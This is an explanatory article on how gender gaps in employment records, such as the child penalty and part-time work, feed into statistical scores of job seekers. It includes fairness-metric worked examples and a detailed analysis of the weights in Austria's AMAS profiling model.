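# How Gender Gaps in Employment Records Carry Over into Algorithmic Scores of Job Seekers and Applicants

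## Gender gaps in employment and the scores built on employment records

Public employment services, the state agencies that register unemployed people, administer their benefits and help them look for work, increasingly use statistical models to estimate each person's chances of finding a job. Employers and job platforms use related models to choose which vacancies a person sees and which applicants a recruiter reads first. These systems work in broadly the same way. An analyst fits a model to the records of people whose outcomes are already known. The model converts a new person's record into a number, usually a probability, and a rule or an official acts on that number.

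Women's employment records differ from men's, largely because of how families divide care. A model fitted to these records reproduces the difference, often even when the analyst has removed gender from the data. Choices made at each step determine how much of the difference reaches the score and whether a woman loses a job or a training place because of it.

Most of the public evidence concerns profiling, the use of a model to score each job seeker's prospects, usually to decide who gets which support. Zezulka and Genin (2024), in *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions*, list Australia, the Netherlands and the Belgian region of Flanders among the places that currently profile job seekers. American states score people who claim unemployment benefit, as Van Landeghem, Desiere and Struyven (2021) describe in *Statistical profiling of unemployed jobseekers*. Austria piloted AMAS, widely known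 as the AMS algorithm, until its data protection authority stopped it in 2020. A second use is job recommendation, in which a platform orders vacancies by how well they seem to fit a person, often based on what similar people clicked on or applied for. A third is candidate ranking, in which software orders applicants by predicted suitability, commonly inferred from an employer's own past choices.

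Some profiling models predict a good outcome, such as a return to work within seven months. Others predict long-term unemployment, defined as registered unemployment beyond a fixed limit, usually twelve months. A high score can therefore indicate good or poor job prospects, depending on the country's model.

### From a record to a probability

Logistic regression is the simplest of the common models. The analyst picks an outcome, the recorded event to predict, and a list of features, the recorded characteristics from which to predict it. Each feature has a weight, or coefficient. For a given person the model adds the weights that apply to a fixed starting value, which gives a sum *z*, and converts the sum into a probability:

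*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

A sum of zero gives 50%, a positive sum gives more, and a negative sum gives less, but the result stays between 0 and 100%. A computer finds the weights by searching for the set that makes the outcomes in the past records most probable.

In an invented model, the starting value is 0.4 and the only feature, a career break of more than a year, has a weight of −0.8. A person without such a break has a sum of 0.4 and a predicted chance of 60%, while a person with one has a sum of −0.4 and a chance of 40%. The model doesn't include gender, but if more women than men have taken long breaks, women's average score will be lower. This is because the break is a proxy, a feature that carries information about gender without naming it. Part-time work and occupation can also be proxies. Newer methods, such as random forests, combine features in ways that are harder to interpret,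 and they pick up proxies just as readily.

A weight also doesn't show why a factor predicts the outcome. Van Landeghem and colleagues stress that a person's employment history tends to predict the length of unemployment well but reveals little about the mechanism. Employers may distrust the gap in a CV, skills may have faded, or a parent may still have no childcare in the afternoon, and each of these would produce the same weight of −0.8.

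### What the records contain

In rich countries, nearly all of the gender gap in employment opens up when people start a family. The child penalty is the lasting fall in women's employment or earnings, relative to men's, after the birth of a first child. In *The Child Penalty Atlas*, Kleven, Landais and Leite-Mariante (2024) estimated the penalty in employment for 134 countries. For women and men separately, they compared employment in each year from the first birth onward with employment in the year before pregnancy, adjusting for age and calendar year. They expressed each change as a percentage of the employment the group would have had without children. The penalty is the change for men minus the change for women, averaged over the years from the birth to ten years after it.

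Few countries have data that follow the same people for that long, so for most of the 134, Kleven and colleagues constructed each parent's past from childless men or women of the right earlier age who matched the parent in education, marital status and urban or rural residence. In the twelve countries where they also had data that tracked the same individuals over time, the two methods gave almost the same results.

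Women's and men's employment typically moves in parallel until a child is born, when women's drops at once and men's does not change. The size of this drop, known as the child penalty, varies widely between countries. In Europe, Kleven and colleagues put it at 14% in Denmark and 50% in the Czech Republic, with Austria among the countries where it is very large. *Explaining Variation in Child Penalties* (Leite-Mariante, Manfredi and Landais, 2025) gives 3% for Norway, 9% for Sweden, 33% for the United Kingdom, 41% for Germany and 45% for Japan.

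Averages don't show how the penalty changes over time, which matters when people are scored as they return to work. The Danish penalty is nearly constant over the ten years, while the Czech one falls from close to 100% when the child is an infant to about 20% ten years on, so most of the Czech mothers who stopped work do return. A Czech woman who registers as a job seeker at the end of her leave has an almost empty recent work history. A model that uses only the last few years of records scores her on the period when the penalty is largest.

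The penalty also varies among mothers. Among adults with a medium level of education and three or more children, 58.9% of women and 91.9% of men had jobs, a gap of 33 points, according to Eurostat figures in Cyprus Mail's *Education level determines gender employment gap for parents in EU* (2026). Among graduates with two children, the rates were 88.0% and 96.7%, a gap of 8.7 points. A single weight for "woman" or for "has children" would therefore fit neither group.

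Many women who stay in work cut their hours. Eurostat's *EU Diversity Month* (2026) reports that 31.7% of women with children in the EU work part-time, compared with 5.1% of men with children. Among people without children, the shares are 19.2% and 7.6%, so parenthood is associated with more part-time work for women and slightly less for men. The figures are higher in Germany, where 50.8% of women and 14.0% of men in jobs covered by social insurance worked part-time in June 2025, according to the Federal Employment Agency's *Female employment at record high* (2026).

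Care accounts for much of this. Agence Europe's *In its updated survey, European Institute for Gender Equality confirms gap* (2026) summarises a 2024 survey of more than 65,000 people in which 41% of women and 20% of men spent over 35 hours a week on childcare. Women were also more likely to say they had cut their working hours for their families. In Spain, 452,000 people, mostly women, worked part-time in 2025 to have more time for dependants, according to *Economically Active Population Survey (EAPS). Sub-sample variables* (2026) from INE, the national statistics office.

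Part-time work can affect who enters the records. OECD's *Persistent gender gaps in paid and unpaid work* notes that women's shorter hours affect their eligibility for unemployment benefit and family leave. People with no benefit to claim have less reason to register as unemployed, and an agency cannot learn from the later careers of people who never register.

Women and men still cluster in different occupations and industries, and women who work full-time earn 11% less than men on average across OECD countries. A model that uses a person's last occupation or last wage therefore also uses partial information about their gender.

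There is less evidence than one might expect on how long unemployment lasts. About one in three unemployed people in the EU had been out of work for a year or more in 2024, according to Eurostat figures in Cyprus Mail's *Over four million people jobless for a year or more in EU* (2025), but these figures do not separate women from men. Zezulka and Genin report a split by gender, using Swiss administrative data from 2003 on roughly 100,000 registered job seekers aged 24 to 55. In these data, 43.6% of women and 39.7% of men became long-term unemployed, a modest difference next to the gap between Swiss citizens (35.7%) and non-citizens (51.5%).

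An older Minnesota study, reviewed by Van Landeghem and colleagues, may help explain why an average can be modest. Being a woman with children under 18 was associated with worse chances of re-employment, while having more children, which the study treated as a sign of economic need, was associated with better chances. The result is fragile because it rests on only 989 usable observations, but it makes sense that children both limit a parent's options and press that parent to take a job quickly.

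### Where women do as well or better

In 2024, 80.8% of working-age men and 70.8% of working-age women in the EU had a job, according to Eurostat's *Gender statistics* (2025). The gap ranged from 0.7 percentage points in Finland to 19.4 in Italy. Unemployment rates were much closer, at 6.3% for women and 6.2% for men across the EU in October 2026, according to Eurostat's *Euro area unemployment at 6.6%* (2026). Women's rate was lower than men's in Germany (3.6% against 4.4%), France (7.8% against 8.8%), Belgium (5.8% against 7.3%) and Austria (6.2% against 6.8%), but more than double men's in Greece (10.7% against 5.1%). In July, women's rate was 0.3 points below men's across the G7 but 0.3 points above it across all OECD countries, according to the OECD's *Unemployment rates updated September 2026* (2026).

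The two sets of figures are consistent because official unemployment counts only people who have looked for work in the past four weeks and could start within two weeks. A mother at home who is not looking for work therefore lowers the employment rate but does not affect the unemployment rate. For example, women in Austria have a lower unemployment rate than men, yet in 2022 the country had the EU's widest gender gap in overall earnings, 41.1%, a measure that combines hourly pay, paid hours and employment.

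A profiling model covers only people who register. The gender gap among them may be smaller than the gap in the population, or reversed, so researchers can't infer it from the national employment rate. Models built in Athens and in Vienna could give the same feature quite different weights.

Women also tend to have more schooling. Among Europeans aged 30 to 34, the share with a degree or other tertiary qualification was 10.8 percentage points higher for women than for men in 2024, and women led in every EU member state. In the German data that Van Landeghem and colleagues discuss, people with more schooling spent fewer months unemployed, so women get some benefit from their schooling in a model that includes education. Leite-Mariante and colleagues estimate that in the richest economies, women would be slightly more likely than men to be employed if marriage and children had no effect on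 who works.

### Thresholds, errors and measures of fairness

To use a probability to make decisions, someone must set a threshold, the score at which people move from one treatment to another. Suppose a service rates everyone with a score of 50% or more as likely to find work and everyone else as unlikely, then waits to see who finds work. The numbers below are invented.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
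| All job seekers | 100 | 100 |
| **Found work** | **40** | **60** |
| rated likely | 32 | 48 |
| rated unlikely | 8 | 12 |
| **Stayed out of work** | **60** | **40** |
| rated likely (missed cases) | 12 | 8 |
| rated unlikely | 48 | 32 |
| Rated likely in total | 44 | 56 |

The base rate, the share of a group for whom the outcome actually occurs, is 40% for women and 60% for men. The model makes two kinds of error. A missed case is a person who stays out of work although the model rated them as likely to find it, and a false alarm is a person who finds work although the model rated them as unlikely to. There are 12 missed cases among the women and 8 among the men.

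The terms "false positive" and "false negative" are confusing here because studies define the positive outcome differently. In *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues (2025) call a missed case a false positive because they treat finding a job as the positive outcome. A study that predicts long-term unemployment would call the same case a false negative.

Achterhold and colleagues point out that where support goes to people with poor predicted prospects, a false alarm costs the agency money because it pays for help the person did not need. In a missed case, a job seeker who needs help goes without it. Moving the threshold trades one error for the other. If the service raised it from 50% to 60%, fewer people would count as likely to find work, so missed cases would fall or stay the same and false alarms would rise or stay the same.

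Researchers have proposed several ways to say whether such a model treats two groups alike:

- **Statistical parity difference** is the difference between women and men in the share given a favourable prediction. Here it is 44% minus 56%, or −12 points.
- **Equal opportunity** looks only at people who did find work, and requires that the model rated the same share of each group as likely to. It did: 32 of 40 women and 48 of 60 men, 80% in both cases.
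- **Equalised odds** asks for that and also for equal rates of missed cases. These are 12 of 60 women and 8 of 40 men, 20% in both cases, so the model passes again.

By two of the three measures the model is fair, and by the other it is not. This is no quirk of the numbers. Write *b* for the base rate, *t* for the share of job finders whom the model rated as likely, and *m* for the rate of missed cases. The share of a group with a favourable prediction is then *bt* + (1 − *b*)*m*. If *t* and *m* are the same for women and men, the difference between the groups comes to

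(*b* for women − *b* for men) × (*t* − *m*)

which is −0.2 × 0.6, or −12 points. It vanishes only if the base rates are equal or if *t* equals *m*. In the second case the model gives a favourable rating to people who will find work exactly as often as to people who will not, and a lottery would do as well.

Of the 44 women rated likely to find work, 32 did (73%), compared with 48 of the 56 men (86%). A favourable rating is therefore less often correct for women than for men, although the error rates are identical. When base rates are unequal, a model that meets equalised odds and rates at least some job finders as likely can avoid this disparity only if everyone it rates likely finds work. Zezulka and Genin cite mathematical work on such conflicts, including proofs from 2016 and 2017, and remark that it has given the field "an air of tragedy".

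Suppose the service still wants parity and adjusts the thresholds so that 50 women and 50 men are rated likely to find work. Six more women then get that rating, and six men lose it. If half of each six go on to find a job, missed cases (people rated likely to find work who don't) rise to 15 of the 60 women who stay out of work (25%) and fall to 5 of the 40 men who do (12.5%). Where training places go to the low-rated group, six women lose access to them, and women who will stay out of work are twice as likely as such men to go without training. Achterhold and colleagues raise the same difficulty in general terms: parity assumes that the groups have similar true chances of finding work, and research on women's prospects suggests that they often do not.

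When a low rating means less help, the calculation is the same but the harm is reversed. Zezulka and Genin therefore doubt that anyone can call a predictor fair without knowing the policy it serves. They would judge the policy by its effect on the gap in long-term unemployment. That seems right for profiling, but it requires far more work from an agency than tabulating error rates, because the agency has to forecast what its help will achieve and for whom.

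Real models make more mistakes than the invented one. In a Flemish comparison that Van Landeghem and colleagues reproduce, the share of job seekers correctly classified as being at high risk of six months or more without work was 66% with a statistical model and between 50% and 58% with a lottery or a simple selection rule.

### Unequal lives, faulty measurement and discrimination

A lower average score for women can arise in quite different ways, and the remedies differ with them.

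Employment records may be correct and still show a gender gap. If 40 of 100 women and 60 of 100 men found work, a model that reproduces those proportions reflects the labour market as it was. Researchers call this historical bias. The inequality exists in the world that produced the data, so better data will not remove it. An agency can still decide how to respond, and one that uses profiling to send more help to people with poor prospects would have good reason to take the difference into account.

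Measurement bias is a fault in the data that affects one group more than another. If ten of the 60 women recorded as out of work had in fact taken jobs that the register does not cover, perhaps as self-employed workers or across a border, the true base rate for women would be 50%, not the recorded 40%. The model would then underrate women while matching its records perfectly. Features can have the same fault. Two years without a job may mostly reflect childcare for women and mostly illness or failed applications for men. If the two kinds of gap have different consequences, a model that gives them the same weight will misjudge some people.

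An auditor can catch some of this by comparing predictions with outcomes separately for women and men. This will reveal a feature that works badly for women, but not a badly recorded outcome, because the outcomes used in the comparison come from the same faulty register.

How a bias is classified sometimes depends on what the score is supposed to mean. For example, a firm whose recruiters have passed over mothers for years might train a ranking model on its past hires. The model may predict very well whom those recruiters would hire, and if the score is meant only as that prediction, its bias is historical. But vendors and employers tend to want the score to show who suits the job, and for that purpose it is wrong because the recruiters' choices were a poor measure of suitability.

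Those recruiters discriminated deliberately, meaning to treat mothers worse. Statistical discrimination requires no such intention. It means using a group's average to judge an individual about whom the decision-maker knows too little. An official who knows only that a job seeker is a woman, and puts her chances of finding work at 40%, is right about the hundred women in the table as a group but too pessimistic about each of the 40 who will find work. A logistic regression with a weight for gender does much the same with finer groups. It deducts the same amount from every woman's sum, even if she has no children or career break and so has not experienced the child penalty that probably accounts for much of the weight.

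Caseworkers who decide without a model are not neutral either. They are also influenced by group averages, and by prejudices that nobody has written down. Van Landeghem and colleagues think that profiling could reinforce existing discrimination, but that a suitably adjusted model might also prevent some of the discrimination that occurs when caseworkers decide at their own discretion. If a model gives a career break a weight of −0.8, someone can at least find that weight and dispute it.

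## The Austrian job-seeker model, coefficient by coefficient

In October 2018 the Viennese research company Synthesis Forschung published weights from AMAS, a working job-seeker model it had built for AMS, the Austrian public employment service. *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell* (Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter, 2018) describes the method and prints one of the model's 96 equations in full. That equation subtracts 0.14 from every woman's sum, and another 0.15 if she has care obligations (responsibility for children or dependent relatives). These two numbers drew most of the public anger, though several other weights in the equation are much larger.

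### From records to three groups

The model used data that AMS already held. *Beurteilung Arbeitsuchender mithilfe eines Algorithmus* (2019), a letter from AMS to Austria's Ombud for Equal Treatment, lists two main sources. One is social insurance records, which begin with the details an employer supplies when registering an employee. The other is what job seekers tell AMS about themselves. AMS checks some entries against public registers or specialists' medical opinions. If an adviser corrects an entry, the next calculation uses the corrected version.

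Allhutter and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*, analysed eight official and technical documents on the system. As far as they could establish, AMS collected no data specifically for it. They also note that the law allows AMS to gather data on how employers recruit, but the model uses none. If employers in a district avoid hiring mothers, the model can therefore reflect this only by giving lower scores to mothers or to people in that district.

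The model predicts two outcomes. The short-term outcome is at least 90 days of unsubsidised work within seven months, and the long-term outcome is at least 180 days within 24 months. The days need not be consecutive. AMS (2019) told the digital rights group epicenter.works that part-time jobs count, provided they carry full social insurance.

Two thresholds then produce three groups:

- **Group A (high prospects):** a short-term score above 66%.
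- **Group C (low prospects):** a long-term score below 25%.
- **Group B (middling prospects):** everyone else.

AMS meant to concentrate its spending on group B. Because groups A and C depend on different scores, a person can have poor prospects for the next few months and still avoid group C. *Arbeitsmarktchancen Assistenz-System* (Marte-Huainigg, 2020), a set of AMS training slides, includes the case of a 42-year-old electrical engineer in Salzburg who had been registered for more than nine months. His short-term score was 25% and his long-term score was 36%, so he was in group B.

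Some fixed rules override the scores. Anyone under 18 goes into group B, nobody under 25 can be in group C, and a person with a firm job offer goes into group A. In other cases the adviser makes the final decision, according to *AMAS Arbeitsmarktchancen-Assistenzsystem* (2019), a leaflet from the labour and social affairs ministry (BMASGK).

The number 96 is the product of two outcomes, four populations and twelve points in time. The largest population is people whose insurance status AMS can trace without gaps over the previous 48 months. Young people, recent migrants and people with fragmented careers have separate models because AMS lacks such complete records for them. The twelve points are the start of registration, every third month up to the 24th, and months 30, 36 and 48. A woman who stays registered for a year is therefore scored with five sets of weights for each outcome, even if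 nothing else about her changes.

AMS first scored job seekers in November 2018, according to *When algorithms divide people* (2019), published by the Austrian Academy of Sciences' institute for technology assessment (ITA). AMS's letter to the Ombud gives the start as December 2019, which must be a mistake because the letter is dated 24 April 2019. AMS wrote that at that stage it had only analysed and categorised people and had not yet treated anyone differently because of a score. Kocher (2021), then labour minister, told parliament that nobody had reviewed the system before the test phase, although its hit rate had been analysed. AMS postponed the national launch to July 2020. In August 2020 the data protection authority banned the system with effect from the start of 2021, and AMS challenged the ban in court.

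### The published equation

Holl and colleagues printed the logistic regression that gives the short-term score at the start of a spell for people with a complete record. Every feature is a yes-or-no question, and each "yes" adds its weight to the starting value of 0.10.

| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| Starting value | 0.10 |
| Female | −0.14 |
| Care obligations | −0.15 |
| Aged 30–49 | −0.13 |
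| Aged 50 or over | −0.70 |
| Citizen of another EU country | +0.16 |
| Citizen of a non-EU country | −0.05 |
| Apprenticeship or intermediate vocational school | +0.28 |
| Upper secondary school, university or similar | +0.01 |
| Health impairment | −0.67 |
| Production job | +0.17 |
| Regional labour market, types 2 to 5 | −0.34, −0.18, −0.83, −0.82 |
| Few days employed in the past four years | −0.74 |
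| Registered in one of the four years | +0.65 |
| Registered in two of them | +1.19 |
| Registered in three or four of them | +1.98 |
| At least one spell of 180 days or more | −0.80 |
| Took part in a support programme | −0.57 |
| Took part in a training programme | −0.21 |
| Took part in a subsidised employment programme | −0.43 |

A person who answers "no" to every question is an Austrian man under 30 with no more than compulsory schooling. He has worked steadily in a service job, has not registered in the past four years and lives in a district with a favourable labour market. His sum is 0.10 and his score is 52%. Some readers were annoyed that this man is the reference, but the choice does not affect anyone's score. If women were the reference group, men would get +0.14 and the starting value would fall by 0.14.

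An apprenticeship adds 0.28 to the sum, while everything from an academic secondary school to a university degree shares one category and adds 0.01. Women's lead over men in higher education therefore adds almost nothing to their sums. Education alone puts a woman with a degree 0.27 below a man with an apprenticeship, which is nearly as much as the deductions for sex and care combined. Holl and colleagues do not explain this odd pattern. One possible reason, though only a guess, is that the short-term outcome is dominated by the lower-paid service jobs and skilled trades that hire quickly.

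The occupation feature is just as coarse. AMS classes every job as either "production" or "services". Allhutter and colleagues doubt that this works for many occupations, because tasks overlap and the international classification of jobs makes no such division. If women hold jobs that AMS classes as services more often than men do, as general occupational patterns suggest, they more often miss the extra 0.17 for production jobs.

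### Two job seekers, 0.29 apart

Take an Austrian man of 40 with an apprenticeship and a service job. He has worked for most of the past four years, registered with AMS in one of them for a few weeks, took part in no programme, and lives in a favourable district. His sum is

0.10 − 0.13 + 0.28 + 0.65 = 0.90

and the logistic formula turns 0.90 into 71%, so he is in group A.

A woman with the same record who also has care obligations loses 0.14 for being a woman and 0.15 for the care obligations. Her sum is then 0.61 and her score 65%, one point too low for group A. AMS counted care obligations only for women because its regressions had found no effect among men, so a man with this record who looked after his children would still score 71%.

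| Job seeker | Sum | Short-term score | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 0.90 | 71% | A |
| Woman without care obligations | 0.76 | 68% | A |
| Woman with care obligations | 0.61 | 65% | B |
| Man with few days employed | 0.16 | 54% | B |
| Woman with care obligations and few days employed | −0.13 | 47% | B |

The table assumes that nobody in it has a long-term score below 25%. The equation for that score is unpublished, but people with such good short-term prospects are unlikely to have one that low.

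The deduction for sex alone leaves the woman in group A. Adding the deduction for care obligations moves her out, because the man's score was only a little above the cutoff. A short work history takes 0.74 off the sum, about two and a half times as much as sex and care combined, and lowers the woman's score from 65% to 47%. It lowers the man's score by almost as much, so he ends up well behind a woman with care obligations and a steady work record.

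The female weight alone therefore understates the gap between women's and men's scores. The model deducts 0.74 from anyone with a short work history, but mothers' employment records make it likely that more women than men have one. When motherhood has shortened a woman's work history, the child penalty enters her score a second time, as missing working days. This effect would remain even if AMS deleted both of the weights that caused the controversy.

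### What the history code rewards

AMAS summarises the four years before a spell of registration in a four-digit code. For the first digit, Holl and colleagues count days of unsubsidised, fully insured employment and divide them by 1,370. The digit is 1 if the result is at least 75% (1,028 days or more) and 2 otherwise. The second digit records in how many of the four years the person had a spell, with three and four treated alike. The third shows whether any spell lasted 180 days or more. The fourth records the most intensive AMS programme the person attended, on a scale from none to subsidised employment.

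The code 1102, for instance, belongs to someone with at least 1,028 working days and, in one of the four years, a spell that lasted less than 180 days and included a training programme. There are 64 combinations of digits, but only 50 can occur, because a person who never registered cannot have had a long spell or a programme.

By the 1,370-day measure, the first digit places anyone with more than about eleven months outside qualifying work below the line, whether they fall short by a week or by three years. A parental leave of more than a year would be enough, unless AMS records the leave as employment because the contract continues. Holl and colleagues do not say whether it does. Subsidised jobs did not count at first, but by March 2020, according to Marte-Huainigg, AMS had made exceptions for some kinds of subsidy and also counted presumed jobs abroad.

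The code helps women in one respect, because it counts days of employment and ignores hours. Someone who worked 20 hours a week for four years gets the same first digit as someone who worked 40. Part-time work, which is far more common among mothers than fathers, therefore doesn't disadvantage a job seeker here as long as the job carries full insurance.

Earlier unemployment raises the score in this equation, though most people would expect the opposite. Spells in one earlier year add 0.65, and spells in three or more add 1.98, the largest weight of all. Holl and colleagues do not discuss why. The most likely explanation is seasonal work. A builder who registers every winter, or a waiter who registers between the summer and winter seasons, has repeatedly gone back to work soon afterwards, often perhaps to the same employer. Somebody registering for the first time in four years may have lost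 a long-held job and have no similar prospect of returning to work soon.

Suppose a bricklayer of 40 with an apprenticeship works eight months of every year and registers for the rest. He has too few working days to reach the 75% line, but his sum is still 0.10 − 0.13 + 0.28 + 0.17 − 0.74 + 1.98 = 1.66, which gives 84% and puts him safely in group A. A woman of the same age, also with an apprenticeship, left a service job for eighteen months to look after a child and now registers for the first time. If AMS treats her record as complete and her leave as time out of work, her sum is 0.10 − 0.14 − 0.13 + 0.28 − 0.15 − 0.74 = −0.78, which gives 31%. Their sums differ by 2.44, and his repeated registrations account for 1.98 of that.

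The claim that the history code favours men in this way is an inference. AMS has not published how many women and men have each code, and many women do seasonal work in Austrian tourism and get the same bonus. The only relevant regional figure is from Salzburg, a province with two tourist seasons, where 51% of people with complete records started their spell in group A, compared with 32% nationally. This is consistent with the explanation but does not prove it, since Salzburg's favourable labour market could also account for some of the difference.

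The weights for programmes may also disadvantage women. All three are negative, most likely because AMS has tended to send people to programmes when their prospects were already poor. AMS told the Ombud that it gives women more than a proportionate share of its support. Women who have received that help will score lower the next time they register than women with an otherwise identical code who received none. This, too, is an inference from the weights, and the size of the effect is unknown.

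### An equation or 81,000 cells

AMAS may never have used the published equation to score anybody. Holl and colleagues describe a second step that turns the results into a table with one row for every possible combination of features. A computer finds the row that matches a new job seeker and copies the score. The engineer in Salzburg, for example, had the entry MAUT30MP00211211, which stands for male, Austrian, aged 30 to 49, higher schooling, production job, no care obligations, no impairment, history code 2112 and the best regional type for both outcomes.

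The table has 81,000 rows, although the factors that Holl and colleagues print beside this total multiply to 108,000. The total is smaller because the model counts care obligations only for women. This leaves three combinations of sex and care instead of four, and three quarters of 108,000 is 81,000. A father with sole responsibility for his children is therefore in the same row as an otherwise identical man without children.

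The source of the score in each row is less clear. In the method paper, Holl and colleagues fit a regression and insert each person's features into it, although they add that the observed results of past job seekers in a row could improve the prediction. Kocher, however, told parliament that AMAS awards no points and compares people with earlier clients who had the same combination of characteristics. He described the regression as a later analysis, made to illustrate how the features matter.

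These accounts have different implications for women. In the equation, every woman loses 0.14, whatever her occupation or location. If the scores come from the rows, the gap between women and men can be large in some rows and absent or reversed in others, and −0.14 is only an average across rows. Allhutter and colleagues object that the model adds the deductions for sex, age and origin as though they were independent, when an older migrant woman may meet a kind of discrimination that neither older men nor Austrian women do. This objection applies to the equation. When the Ombud asked a similar question, AMS answered that combined disadvantages appear in the model only to the extent that they appear in the labour market, and gave the example of older people with health problems. That answer fits Kocher's account better than it fits the published formula.

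However, Marte-Huainigg reports that about 30,500 of the 81,000 combinations had occurred in practice, and that about 7,700 of those contained more than ten cases. In the other three-quarters of occupied rows, one more person finding work would change the success rate by ten percentage points or more. A sensible analyst would not base anyone's score on so few people, and would borrow information from similar rows, as a regression does. The model seems most likely to have combined the two methods, but nobody outside the project could check this.

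Only this one set of weights became public. When epicenter.works asked for the others, AMS said that documenting them would cost about €4,500 and did not supply them. Developing the model had cost around €237,000 before tax. Bachberger-Strolz (2020), in *Profiling, Targeting, Algorithmen, künstliche Intelligenz*, calls the system a black box. Allhutter and colleagues criticize the method paper for explaining routine mathematics at length but leaving terms such as "health impairment" and "care obligations" vague.

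The missing weights matter for women because the published ones do not apply throughout a spell of unemployment. AMS told the Ombud that the model adds to women's scores in long spells because, after a certain length of unemployment, women are more likely than the reference group to take up work. The female weight must therefore change sign between the start of a spell and month 48, but AMS did not say when.

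### Careers with gaps in the record

The published equation may not apply to the woman with eighteen months at home, because AMS needs four years of continuous insurance records to use it. Holl and colleagues cite people returning to work after a break as an example of those with fragmented careers, whose records often don't show AMS whether they were out of work or just not on record. AMS scores these people with a separate model, whose weights nobody outside the project has seen.

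Not every returner would fall into that population. A mother who receives childcare benefit appears in the insurance data, and if those entries are continuous, AMS could treat her record as complete and count the time as a period outside employment. A woman who spent some years at home without any insurance status of her own would be more likely to have gaps. Different models could then score two women with equally long breaks because only one of them had claimed a benefit. This is again an inference from how Holl and colleagues define the populations.

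Being in the fragmented group can lower a job seeker's classification. Among about 8,000 such spells in Vienna, 29% began in group C, and the share in group A rounded to zero. For people with complete records nationwide, the figures were 4% and 32%. Some of this difference is due to Vienna's difficult labour market, and the fragmented group includes many people besides returning parents. Holl and colleagues do not split the group by sex. But if returners are a substantial part of it, AMS had the least information about the people whose careers show the child penalty most clearly.

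Sources differ on what share of people had complete records. Bachberger-Strolz compares the 440,000 spells with fully valid estimates with roughly 1.2 million spells a year, which gives a share of little more than a third. That is probably too low, because the 440,000 include only spells in rows with at least ten cases. Marte-Huainigg's slides imply that about 70% of clients had complete data.

### Accuracy, and where women ended up

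AMS told the Ombud that at least 80 of every 100 people with a score above 66% at the start of their spell worked 90 days in the next seven months. It also said that at least 85 of every 100 people with a long-term score below 25% worked fewer than 180 days in two years. The published hit rates hardly differ by sex. In group A the rate is 80% for both women and men, and in group C it is 84% for women and 85% for men.

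These figures measure precision, which is how often a rating was right among the people who received it. Accuracy is the share of correct predictions among everyone. At the start of a spell of unemployment, groups A and C together contain about 36% of people with complete records. AMS published no precision figure for the other 64%, in group B, arguing that a middling score predicts neither success nor failure. It rejected the Ombud's question about the two types of error for the same reason.

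The 80% precision was largely a result of the thresholds. AMS explained that it had chosen 66% and 25% to reach this level, and that it preferred uncertain cases to fall in the middle group because predictions became less reliable towards 50%. This is a reasonable way to limit the damage from wrong ratings, but it makes the 80% weak evidence of the model's quality. If the scores are realistic, people with scores above 66% will succeed more than 66% of the time, and an agency that wants a higher hit rate only has to raise the threshold. Allhutter and colleagues illustrate this with two invented predictions that both have 80% precision for group A, although one classifies 88% of all people correctly and the other 76%.

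Even with 80% of group A finding enough work, many people in the group need help that their rating does not suggest. Based on the published shares, I estimate that roughly 36,000 women and 105,000 men with complete records began a spell of unemployment in group A. One in five of them, or about 7,000 women and 21,000 men, did not find enough work.

AMS also compared trial scores with the judgement of advisers who knew the circumstances of each case. The two matched in three out of four cases, and where they differed, the advisers tended to be slightly more pessimistic. The agency said that combining model and adviser would surely give the best results, but the rate of agreement does not show which was right when they differed.

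As for women's place in the system, AMS told the Ombud that unemployed women were over-represented in the middle group and under-represented in the low group and especially in the high one. It gave no numbers. The method paper has some for people with complete records at the start of a spell:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Spells | 170,000 | 270,000 |
| Group A | 21% | 39% |
| Group B | 74% | 58% |
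| Group C | 5% | 3% |

The share for group B is 100% minus the other two. The table supports AMS's statement about groups A and B but contradicts it on group C, where women are slightly over-represented. Both can be correct, because AMS was describing the women who were unemployed at the time, and such a snapshot includes many people who have been registered for months. Among people still registered, group C's share rises from 4% at the start of a spell to 45% after twelve months and 65% after 24. If the later models add to women's scores, as AMS said, they could keep enough women out of group C to reverse the small difference at the start.

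The gap in group A is much larger, at 18 percentage points, and the weights for sex and care probably explain only part of it. They can move a woman out of group A only if her score without them would be between 66% and about 72%. Unless unusually many women fall in this range, differences in work history, occupation and schooling must account for much of the rest.

The averages also hide differences among women. In *Ein Algorithmus für Arbeitslosigkeit?*, a summary of a longer study of the system, Allhutter and Mager (2021) report that the system put women with a "migration background" into the low group much more often than men, but they give no figures. Recent migrants have a separate set of models, and after six months 31% of the spells in that population were in group C, but Holl and colleagues do not show how many of those spells were women's.

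## How the choice of outcome and features changes the gap

AMAS counted days in work. *When Small Decisions Have Big Impact* (Kern, Bach and colleagues, 2024) lists Belgium, Denmark and the Netherlands among the countries whose models predict long-term unemployment instead. Nearly all American states predict whether a person will use up their unemployment benefit. These outcomes are nearly equivalent for someone who is always either working or looking for work, but they differ when a person leaves the labour market for a while to look after a child.

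### One career under three outcomes

In an invented example, a mother loses her job and registers as unemployed on 1 January. At the end of April her childminder quits, and she leaves the register to look after her son. She registers again on 1 September and starts a job of 20 hours a week on 1 February the following year. A man without children also registers on 1 January and stays on the register until he starts work on the same day as she does, so both have gone thirteen months without a job.

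| Outcome | Mother | Man |
|---|---|---|
| At least 90 days in work within seven months | Failure, twice | Failure |
| Left the register within twelve months | Success, twice | Failure |
| Avoided more than a year of continuous registration | Success, twice | Failure |

She appears twice because profiling data usually have one record for each spell of unemployment. Her spells lasted four months and five months, so neither was long-term. Kern and colleagues use the German legal definition of long-term unemployment, which ignores interruptions of up to six weeks, but her four months at home were long enough to end the first spell. The data therefore contain two successes for a woman who was out of work for over a year.

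A model fitted to many such careers would rate mothers as less likely than childless men to become long-term unemployed. An agency that prioritizes the people at highest risk would then tend to overlook mothers. Counting days in work avoids this, although a seven-month window leaves little time for an interruption. Both people meet AMAS's longer outcome, 180 days in work within 24 months, if their jobs last and carry full insurance.

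Small gender gaps in long-term unemployment data therefore call for some caution. *The impact of modeling decisions in statistical profiling* (Bach, Kern and colleagues, 2023) uses the same German records and points out that a spell can end without a job, because some people stop contacting the agency. Neither study separates exits to work from other exits, so the results do not show how many of women's short spells ended with them staying at home rather than taking a job.

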